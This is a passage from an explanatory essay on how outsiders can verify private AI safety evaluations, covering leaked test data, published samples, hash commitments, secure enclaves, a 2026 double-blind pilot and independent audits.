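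*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed published studies of closed models and found that some researchers had leaked test data to the developer when they could have avoided it. Companies can promise not to log an evaluator's prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say Google has long relied on such promises and on contracts. Outsiders can't verify that a company has kept these commitments.

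Even when the prompts are public, outsiders may be unable to repeat a test because the model is no longer available. A user post on Google's developer forum, *2.5 Flash vs 3.1 Flash-Lite vs Gemma 4 26B*, gives October 16 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If an evaluator also publishes the model's responses, as HELM does, outsiders can still grade them again with another judge, though they can't collect new ones.

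### What each remedy can prove

If an owner publishes items after retiring them, outsiders can look for faulty items and check the old scores, though they learn nothing certain about the items now in use. Abouzaid and colleagues went further and published their first ten questions before the main test, knowing that they could never use them again. No owner is known to have published a complete retired set from a private safety test. Scale AI did not publish the prompts from its closed 2024 leaderboard. Publishing old attacks is riskier than publishing old mathematics problems, because the attacks may still work on some models.

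Another option is to publish a sample from the same source as the secret items. MLCommons has released 1,200 AILuminate prompts this way, and half of Scale AI's FORTRESS attacks are public. A small sample can miss faults. If 5% of a test's items were faulty, a random sample of 12 would contain no faulty items about half the time, while a sample of 1,200 would contain about 60. Outsiders still have to trust that the sample is random, since the owner could publish only its best items.

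A cryptographic commitment can prove that the owner didn't change a test after seeing the results. Before testing, the owner publishes a hash, which is a short code computed from the test items. Altering a single character of the items changes the hash. When the owner releases the items, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. An owner that publishes a separate hash for each item can reveal a few items to an auditor without exposing the rest. The commitment doesn't show that the items were good or that nobody leaked them.

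First Proof used a similar method for its answers. The mathematicians posted encrypted proofs before inviting people to try the questions, and according to Scientific American, the proofs were due to unlock just before midnight on February 13. No known private safety test has a public commitment of this kind. A published hash would have let outsiders check CAISI's claim that it chose its capability tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance.

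A neutral custodian, such as NIST for face recognition, can hold the items so that no company being tested controls them. This reduces the risk of favoritism but replaces trust in a company with trust in the custodian. For chatbots, the custodian usually still has to send the prompts to the developer.

Confidential computing addresses that last problem by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the operator can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed record of which program is running, which is called attestation. The evaluator and the developer both check this record against the code they approved. The evaluator then sends encrypted prompts, the developer sends encrypted weights, and the program runs the model inside the enclave.

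On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first double-blind test of a commercial company's closed model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused AILuminate prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested it with its own secret prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined, the evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the prompts or responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says only AVERI could decrypt and grade the responses from its test. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used an open-source model in place of a closed one.

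The August pilot shows that an evaluator can test a closed model without revealing the prompts, as long as the hardware is secure and the approved code has no flaws. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, and Google also owned the model, so the evaluators depended on the hardware to keep Google out. The pilot covered only one fairly small model, so it didn't compare developers. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on similar methods, which could lead to tests of more models.

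An enclave doesn't by itself show that the model inside is the one customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing attested results in a public registry, where users could check that they are talking to the audited model. The paper describes a prototype built with Llama 3.1, but no commercial service is known to work this way.

None of these methods replaces an independent audit, in which outsiders read the secret items and check the scoring. The SAT has regular reviews of this kind. Scale AI planned one, and the UL Research Institutes' analysis of AILuminate was not fully independent. There is no known audit of a private AI safety test by people with full access and no ties to its owner. Such an audit would need to expose few prompts. If auditors checked 300 random items and found no faults, they could report, by the rule of three, with 95% confidence that fewer than about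 1% of all items were faulty.
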